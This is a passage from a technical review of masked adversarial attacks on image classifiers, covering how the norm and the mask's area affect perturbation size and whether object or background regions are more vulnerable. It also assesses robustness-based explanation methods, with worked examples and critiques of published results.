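| VGG-16, ResNet-50 | 3.62 | 3.41 | 4.43 | 4.64 |
| ResNet-50, AlexNet | 6.79 | 3.54 | 4.59 | 4.77 |
| ResNet-50, VGG-16 | 3.76 | 2.79 | 3.81 | 4.32 |

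The whole-image column is the least reliable. When the second network was AlexNet, attacks confined to random pixels and attacks confined to the frame both gave smaller averages than attacks on the whole image. Random pixels have no special position, so the importance of a region can't explain their smaller average.

The masked and unmasked averages also cover different images. For each pair of networks, Ozbulak and colleagues started with 2,000 images whose unmasked adversarial examples fooled both. With the smallest masks, only 52 to 73 percent of the masked examples still fooled the second network. The masked averages leave out the rest, which can lower them.

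Dropped images can't be the only cause, because the rule also fails for individual images. In l-infinity, 43 percent of the masked examples were smaller than the unmasked example for the same image. With exact distances, none would be.

The averages are more useful for comparing masks of equal area. In every row, the average perturbation is smallest for the centre and largest for the frame. The centre's averages are 19 to 28 percent below those for random pixels, and the frame's are 4 to 36 percent above. The l-infinity averages follow the same order, apart from one tie. This supports Ozbulak and colleagues' view that the centre has more influence on these networks than the edge, although the dropped images could distort the comparison.

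The reported effect of mask size is less believable. Ozbulak and colleagues write that adding pixels raises the l2 size for central squares and lowers it for frames and random pixels. Their averages show the decrease only for attacks on AlexNet. For VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the largest mask of every type has a higher average than the smallest. On a fixed set of images, the true minimum size could not increase with mask size, at least for squares and frames, where each larger mask contains the smaller ones.

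They also suggest that masked attacks could undermine defences, including certified ones, by succeeding with smaller perturbations than those the defences withstand. Masked attacks can't break a valid certificate, because it guarantees that no perturbation within its radius changes the decision, including one confined to a mask. But they could expose a defence that seems robust only because the unmasked attacks used to test it were weak.

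### How much does area matter on its own?

A mask can raise the distance even if its region is no less important than the rest of the image. A linear classifier with $n$ equal weights $w$ shows by how much. If the mask covers a share $s$ of the features, the dual norm of the permitted weights is $(sn)^{1/q}|w|$ instead of $n^{1/q}|w|$. When the features have no limits, this gives

$$\frac{\rho_m}{\rho} = s^{-1/q}.$$

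In l2, $q$ is 2 and the distance grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{s}$. In l-infinity, $q$ is 1 and the factor is $1/s$. In l1, $q$ is infinite and the distance doesn't change, because the attack can put the whole perturbation on one feature, however many others the mask freezes. If the mask lets the attack change 16 percent of the features, the factors are 2.5 in l2, 6.25 in l-infinity and 1 in l1.

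*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a similar result for nonlinear classifiers in l2, allowing only perturbations that combine $m$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional input space. If the decision boundary is flat enough and $m$ is large, the smallest such perturbation is, with high probability, about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the smallest unrestricted one. Flatness matters because the restricted perturbation has to go further to reach the boundary, and the boundary can curve away over that distance. For $m/d = 0.16$, the theorem requires a radius of curvature at least 31 times the minimum distance to the boundary.

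Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks with 1,000 images each, using a method similar to DeepFool. When $m$ was a quarter of $d$, the average ratio of restricted to unrestricted size was within 1 percent of the prediction. When $m$ was a hundredth of $d$, the average was 4 to 10 percent above the prediction. The ratio varied more for single images, and for a digit classifier at the smallest $m$ its standard deviation was 34 percent of the predicted ratio.

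Those random directions change all pixels at once, so they are not masks. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested masks of randomly chosen input values. They ran PGD with masks of many sizes and plotted its success rate against the budget. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and 10,000 ImageNet images, the curves for different masks nearly coincided once they multiplied the budget by $\sqrt{s}$ in l2 or by $s$ in l-infinity, as the linear formula predicts.

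The l1 results of Godfrey and colleagues fit less well. When weights are unequal, a small random mask will probably miss the largest weight, so the l1 distance rises somewhat. For normally distributed weights, their approximation implies that the distance rises by a factor of about 1.1 when the mask covers 16 percent of a 224 by 224 colour image. The approximation matched their experiments only roughly, and their l1 attack may have been weak.

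By these results, random masks covering 17 percent of an image should multiply the l2 distance by about 2.4. The averages from Ozbulak and colleagues give factors between 0.68 and 1.22. Sign steps do not explain the gap, because on a linear classifier a random mask should also multiply the sign-step size by about 2.4. The low factors are more evidence that the whole-image sizes are too large, although the dropped images may explain part of the gap.

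One way to correct for area is to divide the measured ratio by the predicted one. Moosavi Dezfooli does this in l2 with

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}\;\frac{\text{average distance within the subspace}}{\text{average unrestricted distance}},$$

where a subspace is the set of all combinations of $m$ chosen directions. For random directions, $\gamma$ should be close to 1. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it was lowest for smooth, low-frequency perturbations of a ResNet-50 network and rose for finer patterns, so the network was more vulnerable to smooth changes. The same correction works for a region. If the background covers 64 percent of an image and needs a perturbation 1.5 times as large as the whole image does, then $\gamma = 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, and the background is harder to attack than its area predicts.

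Another way is to attack random masks of the same area and compare the perturbation sizes they need with the size the region needs. This doesn't assume a flat decision boundary, and it accounts for limits on pixel values, which matter more in small regions. It also doesn't require an accurate whole-image distance, because it compares only masks of equal size.

But scattered pixels may be a poor control for a solid region, because a perturbation of isolated pixels can't be smooth, and the ResNet-50 was most vulnerable to smooth perturbations. The centre could therefore have been easier to attack than random pixels partly because its pixels are adjacent. The frame is a counterexample, since its pixels are also adjacent but it was harder to attack than random pixels. A better control for a central square would be a square of the same size elsewhere in the image, as in ExploreADV's window tests.

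### When the norm reverses the ranking

In the linear example, the first feature is easier to attack than the other three together in l2 but harder in l-infinity. The table compares the masked distances with those expected if only the mask's area mattered, given the unmasked distances of 1 and 0.56.

| Norm | Features that may change | Distance | Predicted from area | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
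| l2 | First | 1.25 | 2 | 0.63 |
| l2 | Other three | 1.67 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| l-infinity | First | 1.25 | 2.22 | 0.56 |
| l-infinity | Other three | 1 | 0.74 | 1.35 |

After the correction, the first feature is easier to attack in both norms. The reversal came from area, which affects perturbation size more in l-infinity than in l2.

Some reversals remain even when the regions have equal area. For example, a linear classifier might have a score of 6 and two regions of two features each, with weights (3, 0) in one and (2, 2) in the other. In l2, the distances are 2 and 2.12, so the first region is slightly easier to attack. In l-infinity, they are 2 and 1.5, so the second is easier. A few large weights make a region easier to attack in l2, while a large total absolute weight makes it easier in l-infinity. Both rankings are correct, so anyone claiming that one region matters more should specify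 the norm.

Masking an attack can make its perturbations smaller by one measure and larger by another. When Reddy and Gujral confined the Carlini-Wagner attack to the smallest of their central masks, the average change over all pixels fell by 60 percent, but the range between the largest increase and the largest decrease more than doubled.

### Do the contributions of two regions add up?

For a linear classifier with two classes and no limits on the features, they do, if one measures them in the right way. The squared l2 distance is the squared score divided by the sum of the squared permitted weights. Its inverse therefore adds up over regions that don't overlap:

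$$\frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{\rho_1^2} + \frac{1}{\rho_2^2}.$$

In the running example, the first feature contributes $1/1.25^2 = 0.64$ and the other three contribute $1/1.67^2 = 0.36$, which sum to 1 and match the unmasked distance of 1. In l-infinity, the inverse distances add without squaring ($0.8 + 1 = 1.8 = 1/0.556$). In l1, the unmasked distance equals the smallest masked distance.

For this classifier, 0.64 is the first feature's share of the squared length of the weight vector, not the share of the decision that depends on that feature. More generally, one can define a region's share as $\rho^2/\rho_m^2$. By the ordering rule, this share lies between 0 and 1 when the distances are exact, so the shares of a region and its complement add up to between 0 and 2.

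For other classifiers, the shares need not sum to 1. Suppose a classifier has two features and the score $\max(x_1, x_2) - 0.5$, and its decision changes when the score falls to 0. At the input (1, 1), changing only one feature leaves the maximum at 1 or higher, so the decision stays the same. Lowering both features by 0.5 changes the decision, at an l2 distance of 0.71. Both masked distances are therefore infinite and both shares are 0, even though the decision depends entirely on these two features.

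An image classifier could recognise a dog from either its head or its body. An attack confined to one of these regions would then fail to change the decision, because the other would still support the original class. A large masked distance for a region therefore doesn't show that the region is unimportant.

Replacing the maximum with the minimum gives the opposite result. With the score $\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.5$, lowering either feature by 0.5 changes the decision, and lowering both offers no advantage. All three distances are 0.5, so each share is 1 and the shares sum to 2. A classifier that requires both the head and the body would behave this way.

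The shares can also sum to more than 1 for a linear classifier with more than two classes. Suppose the head contributes 0.9 towards "wolf" and 0.1 towards "sheep", and the body contributes 0.1 towards "wolf" and 0.9 towards "sheep". The contributions to each class add up to 1, so an unmasked attack needs a distance of 1 to reach either class. The easiest class to reach is "wolf" when the attack is confined to the head and "sheep" when it is confined to the body, so both shares are 0.9 and their sum is 1.8. Repeating the comparison with a fixed target class removes this effect.

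Squaring the distances magnifies the effect of their errors on the shares. If a masked attack overestimates the distance by 20 percent, the region's share comes out 31 percent too small. If the unmasked attack makes the same error, the share comes out 44 percent too large. Shares that don't sum to 1 are evidence of interaction between regions only when the attacks are accurate and have the same target class.

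### A procedure for comparing regions

A comparison of regions should include the following steps.

1. **Run the same attack everywhere.** Attack the whole image, the region and its complement with one minimum-norm attack, and apply the mask at every step. Give each run the same budget of steps and random starts, then double the budget to see whether the sizes still fall. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a similar check for success rates. It matters most for small masks. With their smallest mask, Reddy and Gujral needed almost 7 times as many iterations for the Carlini-Wagner attack as on the whole image, and nearly 24 times as many for PGD.

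2. **Measure several norms.** Use l2 and l-infinity at least, with an attack that minimises each. Adjust the step size to the mask as well. Godfrey and colleagues found that some standard step sizes were too small for PGD to use its whole budget.

3. **Check the ordering.** For each image, compare the masked sizes with the unmasked one. If a masked size is smaller, use it as the new unmasked size, and report how often this happened. One l0 attack found halves of images easier to change than whole images, which this check would have flagged.

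4. **Attack random controls.** For each image, choose masks of the same area and a similar shape at random positions. If the region needs a smaller perturbation than all of 19 such masks, the probability of that result is 1 in 20 for a region that is no different from the controls.

5. **Compare image by image.** Divide the region's distance by the control's or the whole image's distance before averaging. Suppose the region and the whole image need 2 and 1 for one image, and 10 and 10 for another. The ratio of the averages is 1.09, because the second image dominates, while the average of the two ratios is 1.5. The median ratio is safer still if some masked attacks fail.

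6. **Report every failure.** A masked attack may fail because it is weak or because no suitable perturbation exists. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test that can help to tell a weak attack from a robust classifier. The evaluator modifies the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and checks whether the attack finds it. For a masked attack, that example should lie inside the mask.

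## Which regions have masked attacks found to matter?

Masked attacks on image classifiers usually change the decision more easily when confined to the object than when confined to the background, but many decisions also change when only the background is altered. Showing that the object is easier to attack requires comparing the smallest successful perturbation confined to each region, while showing that only the object is vulnerable requires proving that no background perturbation of any size works. Most of the experiments below instead report how often an attack succeeded within a fixed budget, and the comparisons of object and background don't match the areas of the two regions.

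### Object against background

In the erasure experiment by Luo and colleagues, AlexNet's accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when they kept only the background part of the perturbation than when they kept only the object part. They counted a prediction as correct if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. GoogLeNet and VGG showed the same pattern.

The erasure is less of a problem for the fast gradient sign attack than for the L-BFGS attack. The L-BFGS perturbations were concentrated on the object, so the background part had little chance of changing the decision. The fast gradient sign attack takes a single sign step, and a mask has the same effect before or after that step, so this part of the experiment amounts to a masked attack, though a weak one. The gap between object and background appeared there too, but it could still come partly from the difference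 in area, or from background perturbations that a single step misses.

In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead searched within each region. They used segmentation software to separate foreground from background, then let the attack change one, three or five pixels to any colour. The search used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate changes and replaces them with better ones, without using gradients. The table gives the success rates for one pixel, on 500 images per CIFAR-10 network and 420 per ImageNet network. The last two columns are differences between these rates. A successful pixel must lie in one region or the other, so the whole-image rate minus the background rate is the share of images whose classification only a foreground pixel can change.

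| Network | Whole image | Foreground | Background | Foreground only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv, CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
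| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.5% |

If the search missed no successful attacks, very few images were vulnerable only through the background. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, altering one background pixel could change the decision for 91 images, and for 82 of these, altering one foreground pixel could too. For another 126 images, only a foreground pixel worked. These counts cover only one-pixel attacks, and altering two or three background pixels might work on many of the 126 images.

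The search missed some perturbations, at least with larger budgets. An attack that may change five pixels may also change just three, so its true success rate cannot be lower than the three-pixel rate. But on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, the measured rate fell from 79.6 percent with three pixels to 79.0 percent with five in the foreground, and from 51.4 to 48.2 percent in the background. Wang and colleagues also ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes. Counting an image as vulnerable if any of these searches succeeded raises the five-pixel rates to 90.6 percent in the foreground and 66.8 percent in the background. The single search had missed more in the background, so the gap between the regions shrinks from 31 to 24 percentage points.

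Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (*Top-GAP*, 2024) found a much smaller difference in photographs of birds. They used the fast gradient sign method to change every pixel value of either the bird or the background by 1, on the 0 to 255 scale. Attacking the bird caused more errors than attacking the background, by 1.6 points on EfficientNet-B0, 2.2 on ResNet-18 and 7.8 on ConvNeXt-tiny. They conclude that these networks concentrate on all pixels equally.

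If a sign attack confined to the bird and one confined to the background do equal damage to a linear classifier, the average absolute weight per pixel is the same in both regions only if they are the same size. If the background had four times as many pixels as the bird, the average would be four times as large on the bird.

The paper's own method, Top-GAP, trains networks to rely on fewer image locations. It averages only the highest values in the network's final evidence map for each class, and a penalty pushes the map's values towards zero. With this training, the gap between bird and background rose to 6.4, 6.5 and 13.2 points on the same three architectures. This is consistent with the networks relying less on the background, but the evidence is weak because the attack took only one step. On CIFAR-10, increasing PGD at 8/255 from 20 to 50 steps reduced a Top-GAP network's accuracy from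 51.7 to 31.3 percent, so short attacks overstate how robust these networks are.

The object was easier to attack than the background on all 12 conventionally trained networks in these three studies. The difference ranged from under 2 points in the bird photographs to about 40 in the erasure experiment. The norm probably explains part of this variation. A one-pixel attack depends on the most influential pixel in a region, while a sign step adds up small effects over the whole region, which favours attacks on a large background.

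### When the attack may change only the background

Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* that perturbing only the background can change a classifier's decision. They used an object detector to draw a box around the object in each of nine photographs, then ran PGD on the pixels outside the box. After the attack, Inception v3 no longer ranked the correct class among its top ten guesses for any of the photographs, and its average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002. In the hammer photograph, the attack changed only 15.5 percent of the pixels. One photograph, of a kite, was already misclassified before the attack, and nine images are too few to estimate how often this works.

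Their tests on small images covered whole datasets but treated everything outside the middle of the image as background. Attacking only this background with a budget of 0.3 reduced accuracy from 99.19 to 0.08 percent on MNIST and from 95.17 to 59.26 percent on CIFAR-10. The middle seems to matter much more on CIFAR-10, where the average cross-entropy loss was 54.0 when PGD could change the whole image and 2.96 when it could change only the outer pixels. On MNIST, the two figures were 68.2 and 61.8.

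The CIFAR-10 figure may understate the effect of perturbing the outer pixels. Rothberg and colleagues' training algorithm runs PGD on the whole image, then erases the perturbation from the protected pixels by restoring their original values. If they used the same routine for the test, an attack optimised on the outer pixels alone could have caused more errors.

Training networks on CIFAR-10 images with perturbed outer pixels reduced the loss under the outer-pixel attack from 2.96 to 0.23, but the loss under the whole-image attack only fell from 54.0 to 45.4. Protecting the outer pixels therefore did little to protect the rest of the image. On MNIST, however, the same training reduced the whole-image loss from 68.2 to 0.55.

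Changing a much smaller part of the background can also be enough if the change is allowed to be visible. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, replaced a 42 by 42 pixel square, about 2 percent of the image, with noise optimised to fool Inception v3. They placed the square near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the main object.

In their first experiment, they optimised the noise separately for each image, target class and location, and allowed values that no real image contains. The noise changed the network's decision in 98 percent of 110 cases, and produced the target class with at least 90 percent confidence in 79 percent. Elsewhere, the paper gives the second result as 75 out of 100. These results don't apply directly to the masked minimum distance, which requires a valid input.

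A second experiment kept the noise within the valid range. Karmon and colleagues trained 14 patches, each for a different target class, to work on many images and at many positions. They placed each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new images, and 78.9 percent of the attempts changed the original decision. At least 79 of the 100 images therefore have a finite masked minimum distance in that corner, because the share of images that at least one patch fools can't be smaller than the patches' average success rate. Patches optimised for individual images might fool more of them.

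The experiment shows that an attack confined to a corner can succeed, but not how corners compare with other regions, because Karmon and colleagues did not test the corner patch against an equally large one on the object. Success also depended on the rest of the image. The patch for "baseball" succeeded on 98 percent of attempts with bananas and 18 percent with academic gowns, and most of the other 13 patches never worked on the gowns.

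How much the exact position of a perturbation matters depends on how the attacker optimised it, so a perturbation that stops working when moved doesn't show that its original location was special. Karmon and colleagues found that shifting a patch made for one image and location by a single pixel restored the network's original classification. But a patch trained at many positions, without limits on its values, changed the decision at 97 percent of the positions tested. Luo and colleagues saw similar sensitivity in perturbations of whole images. Cropping the perturbed image to the object, which also enlarges it, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 0.5 to 78.0 percent, almost the same as on unaltered images.

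Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, tested the reverse restriction, letting the attacker change only the object. They blacked out the background of every image and trained new networks on these images. The table compares these networks under object-only attacks with ordinary networks under whole-image attacks. Both attacks use PGD at 8/255.

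| Images and training | Accuracy, whole image attacked | Accuracy, object attacked | Object's share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, ordinary | 2.3% | 3.0% | 56% |
| Everyday objects, adversarial | 30.8% | 53.6% | 56% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 18.7% | 38.4% | 25% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 55.3% | 64.6% | 25% |

The first row shows that changes to the object are enough to fool an ordinary network on nearly every image. The other rows don't measure how much the background contributed to the attack, because the networks and their inputs changed along with the mask. For everyday objects, blacking out the background also raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unattacked images by 11 points. Vaishnavi and colleagues point out that a smaller attackable area should also improve robustness. Attacking the original networks with an object mask would have avoided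 changing the networks and inputs, though the attackable area would still have been smaller.

### Top and bottom halves

The two halves of an image have equal areas, so comparing them avoids one of the main difficulties in comparing objects with backgrounds. Sooksatra and Rivas attacked MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs over the whole image, only the top half, or only the bottom half. The table gives success rates on some of the digits for one of their attacks, an iterative sign attack whose budget rose in steps of 0.02 up to 0.16.

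| Digit | Whole image | Top half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 5.6% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 57.9% | 22.0% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 62.0% | 21.1% |
| 7 | 99.1% | 14.6% | 92.0% |
| All ten digits | 88.0% | 37.2% | 37.5% |

Averaged over all digits, the top and bottom halves look equally vulnerable, but a 4 is much easier to change through its top half and a 7 through its bottom half. The paper says its rates come from 200 images, but a rate such as 99.91 percent for a single digit would need more than a thousand images of that digit. The rates probably come from the full test set.

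In an example from Sooksatra and Rivas, attacks on the whole image of a 4 and on its top half both turned it into a 9, because small changes can join the two upper strokes. Attacks on the bottom half needed larger perturbations and produced a 3, a 5 or an 8, depending on the attack. The l0 attack on the bottom half changed so many pixels that the result clearly looks like a 3 to a person, and they counted it as a failure.

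On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on almost every image, so its average perturbation sizes are easier to interpret. The mean l2 size was 0.173 for the whole image, 0.270 for the top half (1.56 times as large) and 0.256 for the bottom half (1.48 times). If only area mattered, the factor would be 1.41, so on average the halves were only slightly harder to attack than their area implies.

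Again, which half was easier to attack depended on the class. The top half needed a smaller perturbation on average for all six animal classes, and the bottom half did for all four vehicle classes. The average size was 0.482 in the top half and 0.348 in the bottom half for automobiles, and 0.167 and 0.256 for dogs. The iterative sign attack gave the same split between animals and vehicles. This might be because heads tend to be near the top of a picture and wheels and hulls near the bottom, but the experiment didn't test this.

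The average perturbation sizes for MNIST are misleading. For the iterative sign attack, the reported average is 0.090 for the whole image and 0.044 for each half, which makes the halves look easier to attack. The sign attacks used no budget below 0.02, yet some of the listed averages are as low as 0.0016, so failed attacks must have been counted as zeros. Dividing the averages by the success rates gives about 0.10 for the whole image and 0.12 for each half, so the halves need larger perturbations, as expected.

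The l0 attack, JSMA, broke the ordering rule for a different reason. On ship images, it changed an average of 25.4 values when it could use the whole image but 22.5 when limited to the bottom half, with a success rate of about 99 percent in both cases. Sooksatra and Rivas attribute this to JSMA choosing features by slope without considering how far a value can still move, so it may choose a pixel that is already almost white. Masking out the top half removed some of these poor choices.

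Their main aim was to predict the easier half without running an attack. They give each feature a sensitivity score,

$$s_i = \left|\min\left(0,\ \frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial x_i}\cdot\sum_{k \neq y}\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}\cdot C_i\right)\right|,$$

where $Z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, the $Z_k$ are the other logits, and $C_i$ is how far the feature can move in the direction that lowers $Z_y$. The score is zero unless a change in the feature moves the correct logit and the sum of the others in opposite directions. If raising a pixel lowers the correct logit with slope −2 and raises the others with a total slope of 3, the score is $2 \times 3 \times 0.2 = 1.2$ for a pixel at 0.8 and $2 \times 3 \times 0.9 = 5.4$ for a pixel at 0.1. A region's score is the sum over its features.

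On 200 images from each dataset, the half of the image with the higher score was easier to attack in 65.9 percent of cases on MNIST and 72.35 percent on CIFAR-10, averaged over four attacks, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The score uses only the gradient at the original image, and the gradient can change on the way to the decision boundary. The attacks also follow gradients, so their agreement with the score is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent measure would be.

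### Small regions

How vulnerable a small region looks can depend heavily on the attack. The table gives the full success rates for the central masks that Reddy and Gujral tested on 50 images against Inception v3, with mask sizes as stated in their paper.

| Mask size | Fast gradient sign | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole image) | 76% | 100% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 72% | 100% | 88% |
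| 0.5 | 60% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 36% | 72% |

With the smallest mask, the same region looks fairly safe under the two sign attacks and quite vulnerable under the Carlini-Wagner attack, probably mainly because their budgets differ. The sign attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.05 in one case and 0.02 in the other, while the Carlini-Wagner attack could make larger changes to fewer pixels. A fixed l-infinity limit will make small regions look robust because they contain fewer pixels to change.

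The columns are not strictly comparable, since Reddy and Gujral counted the fast gradient sign attack as successful if it halved the network's confidence, whether or not the decision changed. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on three more images with the 0.75 mask than with the whole image, so the whole-image attack must have missed perturbations that exist. Reddy and Gujral also report that the range of PGD's changes nearly quadrupled with the smallest mask. With a step of 0.01 and a limit of 0.02, the range could at most double, so the attack may not have enforced its limit as described.

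Other studies choose small regions by their estimated importance. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, presented in April 2026) divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides random sets of superpixels to estimate how much each one supports the classifier's decision, then perturbs the most important ones first. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack fooled Inception v3 99.6 percent of the time, with an average of 72 queries and an l2 size of 2.62. Five earlier attacks that also use only the classifier's scores needed 383 to 1,907 queries and l2 sizes of 3.6 to 5.0.

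This suggests that regions whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence are also good places to attack. A stronger test would have been to perturb the least important superpixels with the same method and compare the perturbation sizes. The reported sizes are also far from the smallest possible. When Ho and colleagues targeted a particular wrong class, the attack succeeded on 65.7 percent of images with an average size of 0.48. Any perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class also succeeds as an untargeted attack, so for most of these images the untargeted attack could have used a much smaller perturbation than it did.

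### Other networks and kinds of attack

The studies above mainly attack convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. *PASTA* (2026) tested how position affects backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with training so that a chosen pattern, called a trigger, later changes the decision. In vision transformers, triggers that replaced a whole patch were significantly less effective in the four corners than elsewhere. This may not be true of ordinary adversarial perturbations, because a backdoor trigger works only after the network has been trained to respond to it.

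*Vision Transformers* (2025) tested transformers against adversarial patches designed for convolutional networks. The patches' success rates ranged from 40 to 99.97 percent, depending on the model. The study leaves the effect of patch size and position to future work, so it shows that a local change can fool these models but not where they are most sensitive.

Adding an object to the background can also change where an attack acts. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, use an image generator to place a second, less prominent object in the scene before the attack begins. Their attack has no small limit on the perturbation and scales each update to a fixed overall size. If the gradient has length 3 on the main subject and 4 on the rest of the image, the subject's share of the update is $3/\sqrt{9+16} = 0.6$. A second object with a gradient of length 12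 reduces that share to $3/\sqrt{9+16+144} = 0.23$. This calculation assumes that the new object leaves the other gradients unchanged, which may not be true. Jiang and colleagues report that the main subject survived strong attacks better with the second object present. They also cite a 2020 study by Dong and co-workers in which perturbing the object was more effective than perturbing the background.

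The vulnerable part of an object can differ between networks. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* searched for a mask within a stop sign separately for each network. The perturbations looked like stickers for one network and like faint noise for another. In a test with printed signs and a moving camera, perturbations made with the attack's inconspicuous setting fooled three networks trained on American signs 100, 52 and 0 percent of the time. The inconspicuous perturbation never fooled a network trained on German signs, but a lower threshold for including pixels in the mask and weaker penalties on the noise produced a more visible perturbation that fooled it every time.

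## Do masked attacks explain why a classifier decided as it did?

A masked attack finds the smallest change inside a region that alters a classifier's decision, while an explanation should identify the features that produced the decision. The two can point to different regions, because a classifier may be sensitive to changes in a region that contributed little to its decision, or may rely on a region where changes alone cannot alter the decision.

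Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation Through Robustness Analysis*, argue that masked minimum distances can nevertheless show which features matter. They start from an idea behind most methods that rank features by importance: a set of features matters if changing it changes the classifier's output. They then make two assumptions:

- While the important features stay fixed, changes to the other features have less influence, so a perturbation has to be large to change the decision.
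- While all the other features stay fixed, even small changes to the important ones can easily change the decision.

Given these assumptions, two masked minimum distances measure how good a chosen set of features is. A good set has a large outside distance, which is the minimum for attacks that may change only features outside the set, and a small inside distance, which is the minimum for attacks that may change only features in the set.

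Both assumptions hold for a linear classifier. In the running example, with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) and a score of 5, choosing the first feature gives an outside l2 distance of 1.67 and an inside distance of 1.25. Choosing the fourth gives an outside distance of 1.02 and an inside distance of 5, so the first feature is better on both measures. The measures always agree for a linear classifier, because the inverse squares of the two distances sum to a constant. In a deep network they can disagree, so it makes sense to report both, as Hsieh and colleagues do.

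They describe sets that do well on these measures as "loosely necessary and sufficient" for the decision. A large outside distance shows that the set is enough to preserve the decision only against changes smaller than that distance. A small inside distance shows that one particular change to the set alters the decision, whereas strict necessity would require the decision to change whenever the set lost its original content.

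### Searching for the best set

There are too many possible sets to try them all, so Hsieh and colleagues build the set greedily. The simplest version repeatedly adds the feature that improves the measure most, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose fixing A or B alone leaves the outside distance at 1, fixing both raises it to 3, and fixing C always adds 0.1. The greedy search adds C first, although fixing A and B together would raise the distance far more.

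Hsieh and colleagues therefore score each feature by its Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory. The Banzhaf value is the average change in the outcome when the feature is added to a random subset of the others. B and C have four subsets. Adding A leaves the outcome unchanged for the two without B and raises it by 2 for the two with B, so A's value is 1, compared with 0.1 for C. The search now starts with A or B.

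In practice, a linear regression on 5,000 random subsets estimates the values. The search adds the top 5 percent of features, then re-estimates the values for the rest. Each subset needs its own masked attack, which Hsieh and colleagues run using PGD with a binary search over l2 budgets. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, count more than 50,000 attacks for a single explanation.

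### Results, and a method that optimises its own score

Hsieh and colleagues tested the search on 100 inputs each from MNIST, ImageNet and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of texts sorted by topic. They measured the distances for sets containing 5 to 45 percent of the features and used the area under the curve of distance against set size as the score. The table below gives the scores for ImageNet. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by averaging over many combinations of present and missing features, and expected gradients averages gradients over many reference images.

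| Ranking method | Outside (higher is better) | Inside (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search with Banzhaf values | 31.62 | 43.97 | 183.66 | 219.52 |
| Plain gradient | 27.13 | 45.53 | 86.16 | 276.78 |
| Expected gradients | 26.88 | 48.82 | 150.81 | 244.88 |
| SHAP | 18.25 | 60.02 | 28.06 | 143.27 |
| Random | 17.98 | 56.11 | 31.73 | 314.82 |

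The Banzhaf search has the best outside and inside scores, but its lead over the plain gradient on the inside score is not statistically significant. The gradient takes 0.02 seconds per image, while the Banzhaf search takes 136 seconds. The Banzhaf values help, since the simple greedy search scored only 21.16 outside and 58.45 inside, and its inside score is slightly worse than random. The Banzhaf search also clearly beat a random ranking on MNIST (98.01 against 64.44 outside, 82.81 against 193.75 inside).

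Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that a search that optimises these two scores can be expected to do well on them, so they added two standard tests. The deletion test replaces the highest-ranked features, here with random values, and records how strongly the classifier still supports its original class. The insertion test keeps only those features and replaces the rest. The Banzhaf search did best on the insertion test on ImageNet, but SHAP did best on the deletion test by a wide margin.

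Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP did best because it picked pixels that are vulnerable to perturbation but have no visible meaning. SHAP's inside score makes this doubtful. If its pixels were easy to attack, small changes to them should have altered the decision, but the changes needed were slightly larger than for randomly chosen pixels. SHAP's pixels could still be vulnerable to the large random changes used in the deletion test.

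Fel and colleagues later retested the Banzhaf search alongside their own method and others. It had the best inside score on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the lowest insertion score of any method on MNIST and ImageNet. They attribute its good inside score on MNIST to the use of PGD both to build and to grade the explanation. The ImageNet result may differ from the original because the retest used a VGG-16 instead of a ResNet. Either way, a good score on masked distances doesn't guarantee a good score when pixels are replaced.

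For the texts, Hsieh and colleagues also asked 30 people to mark the words most relevant to each topic. Of the five words that the Banzhaf search ranked highest, 68 percent matched people's choices, compared with 63 percent for expected gradients. For the top word alone, expected gradients matched more often, 90 percent of the time compared with 83 percent for the Banzhaf search. This test measures agreement with people, who may choose different words from the ones the classifier uses.

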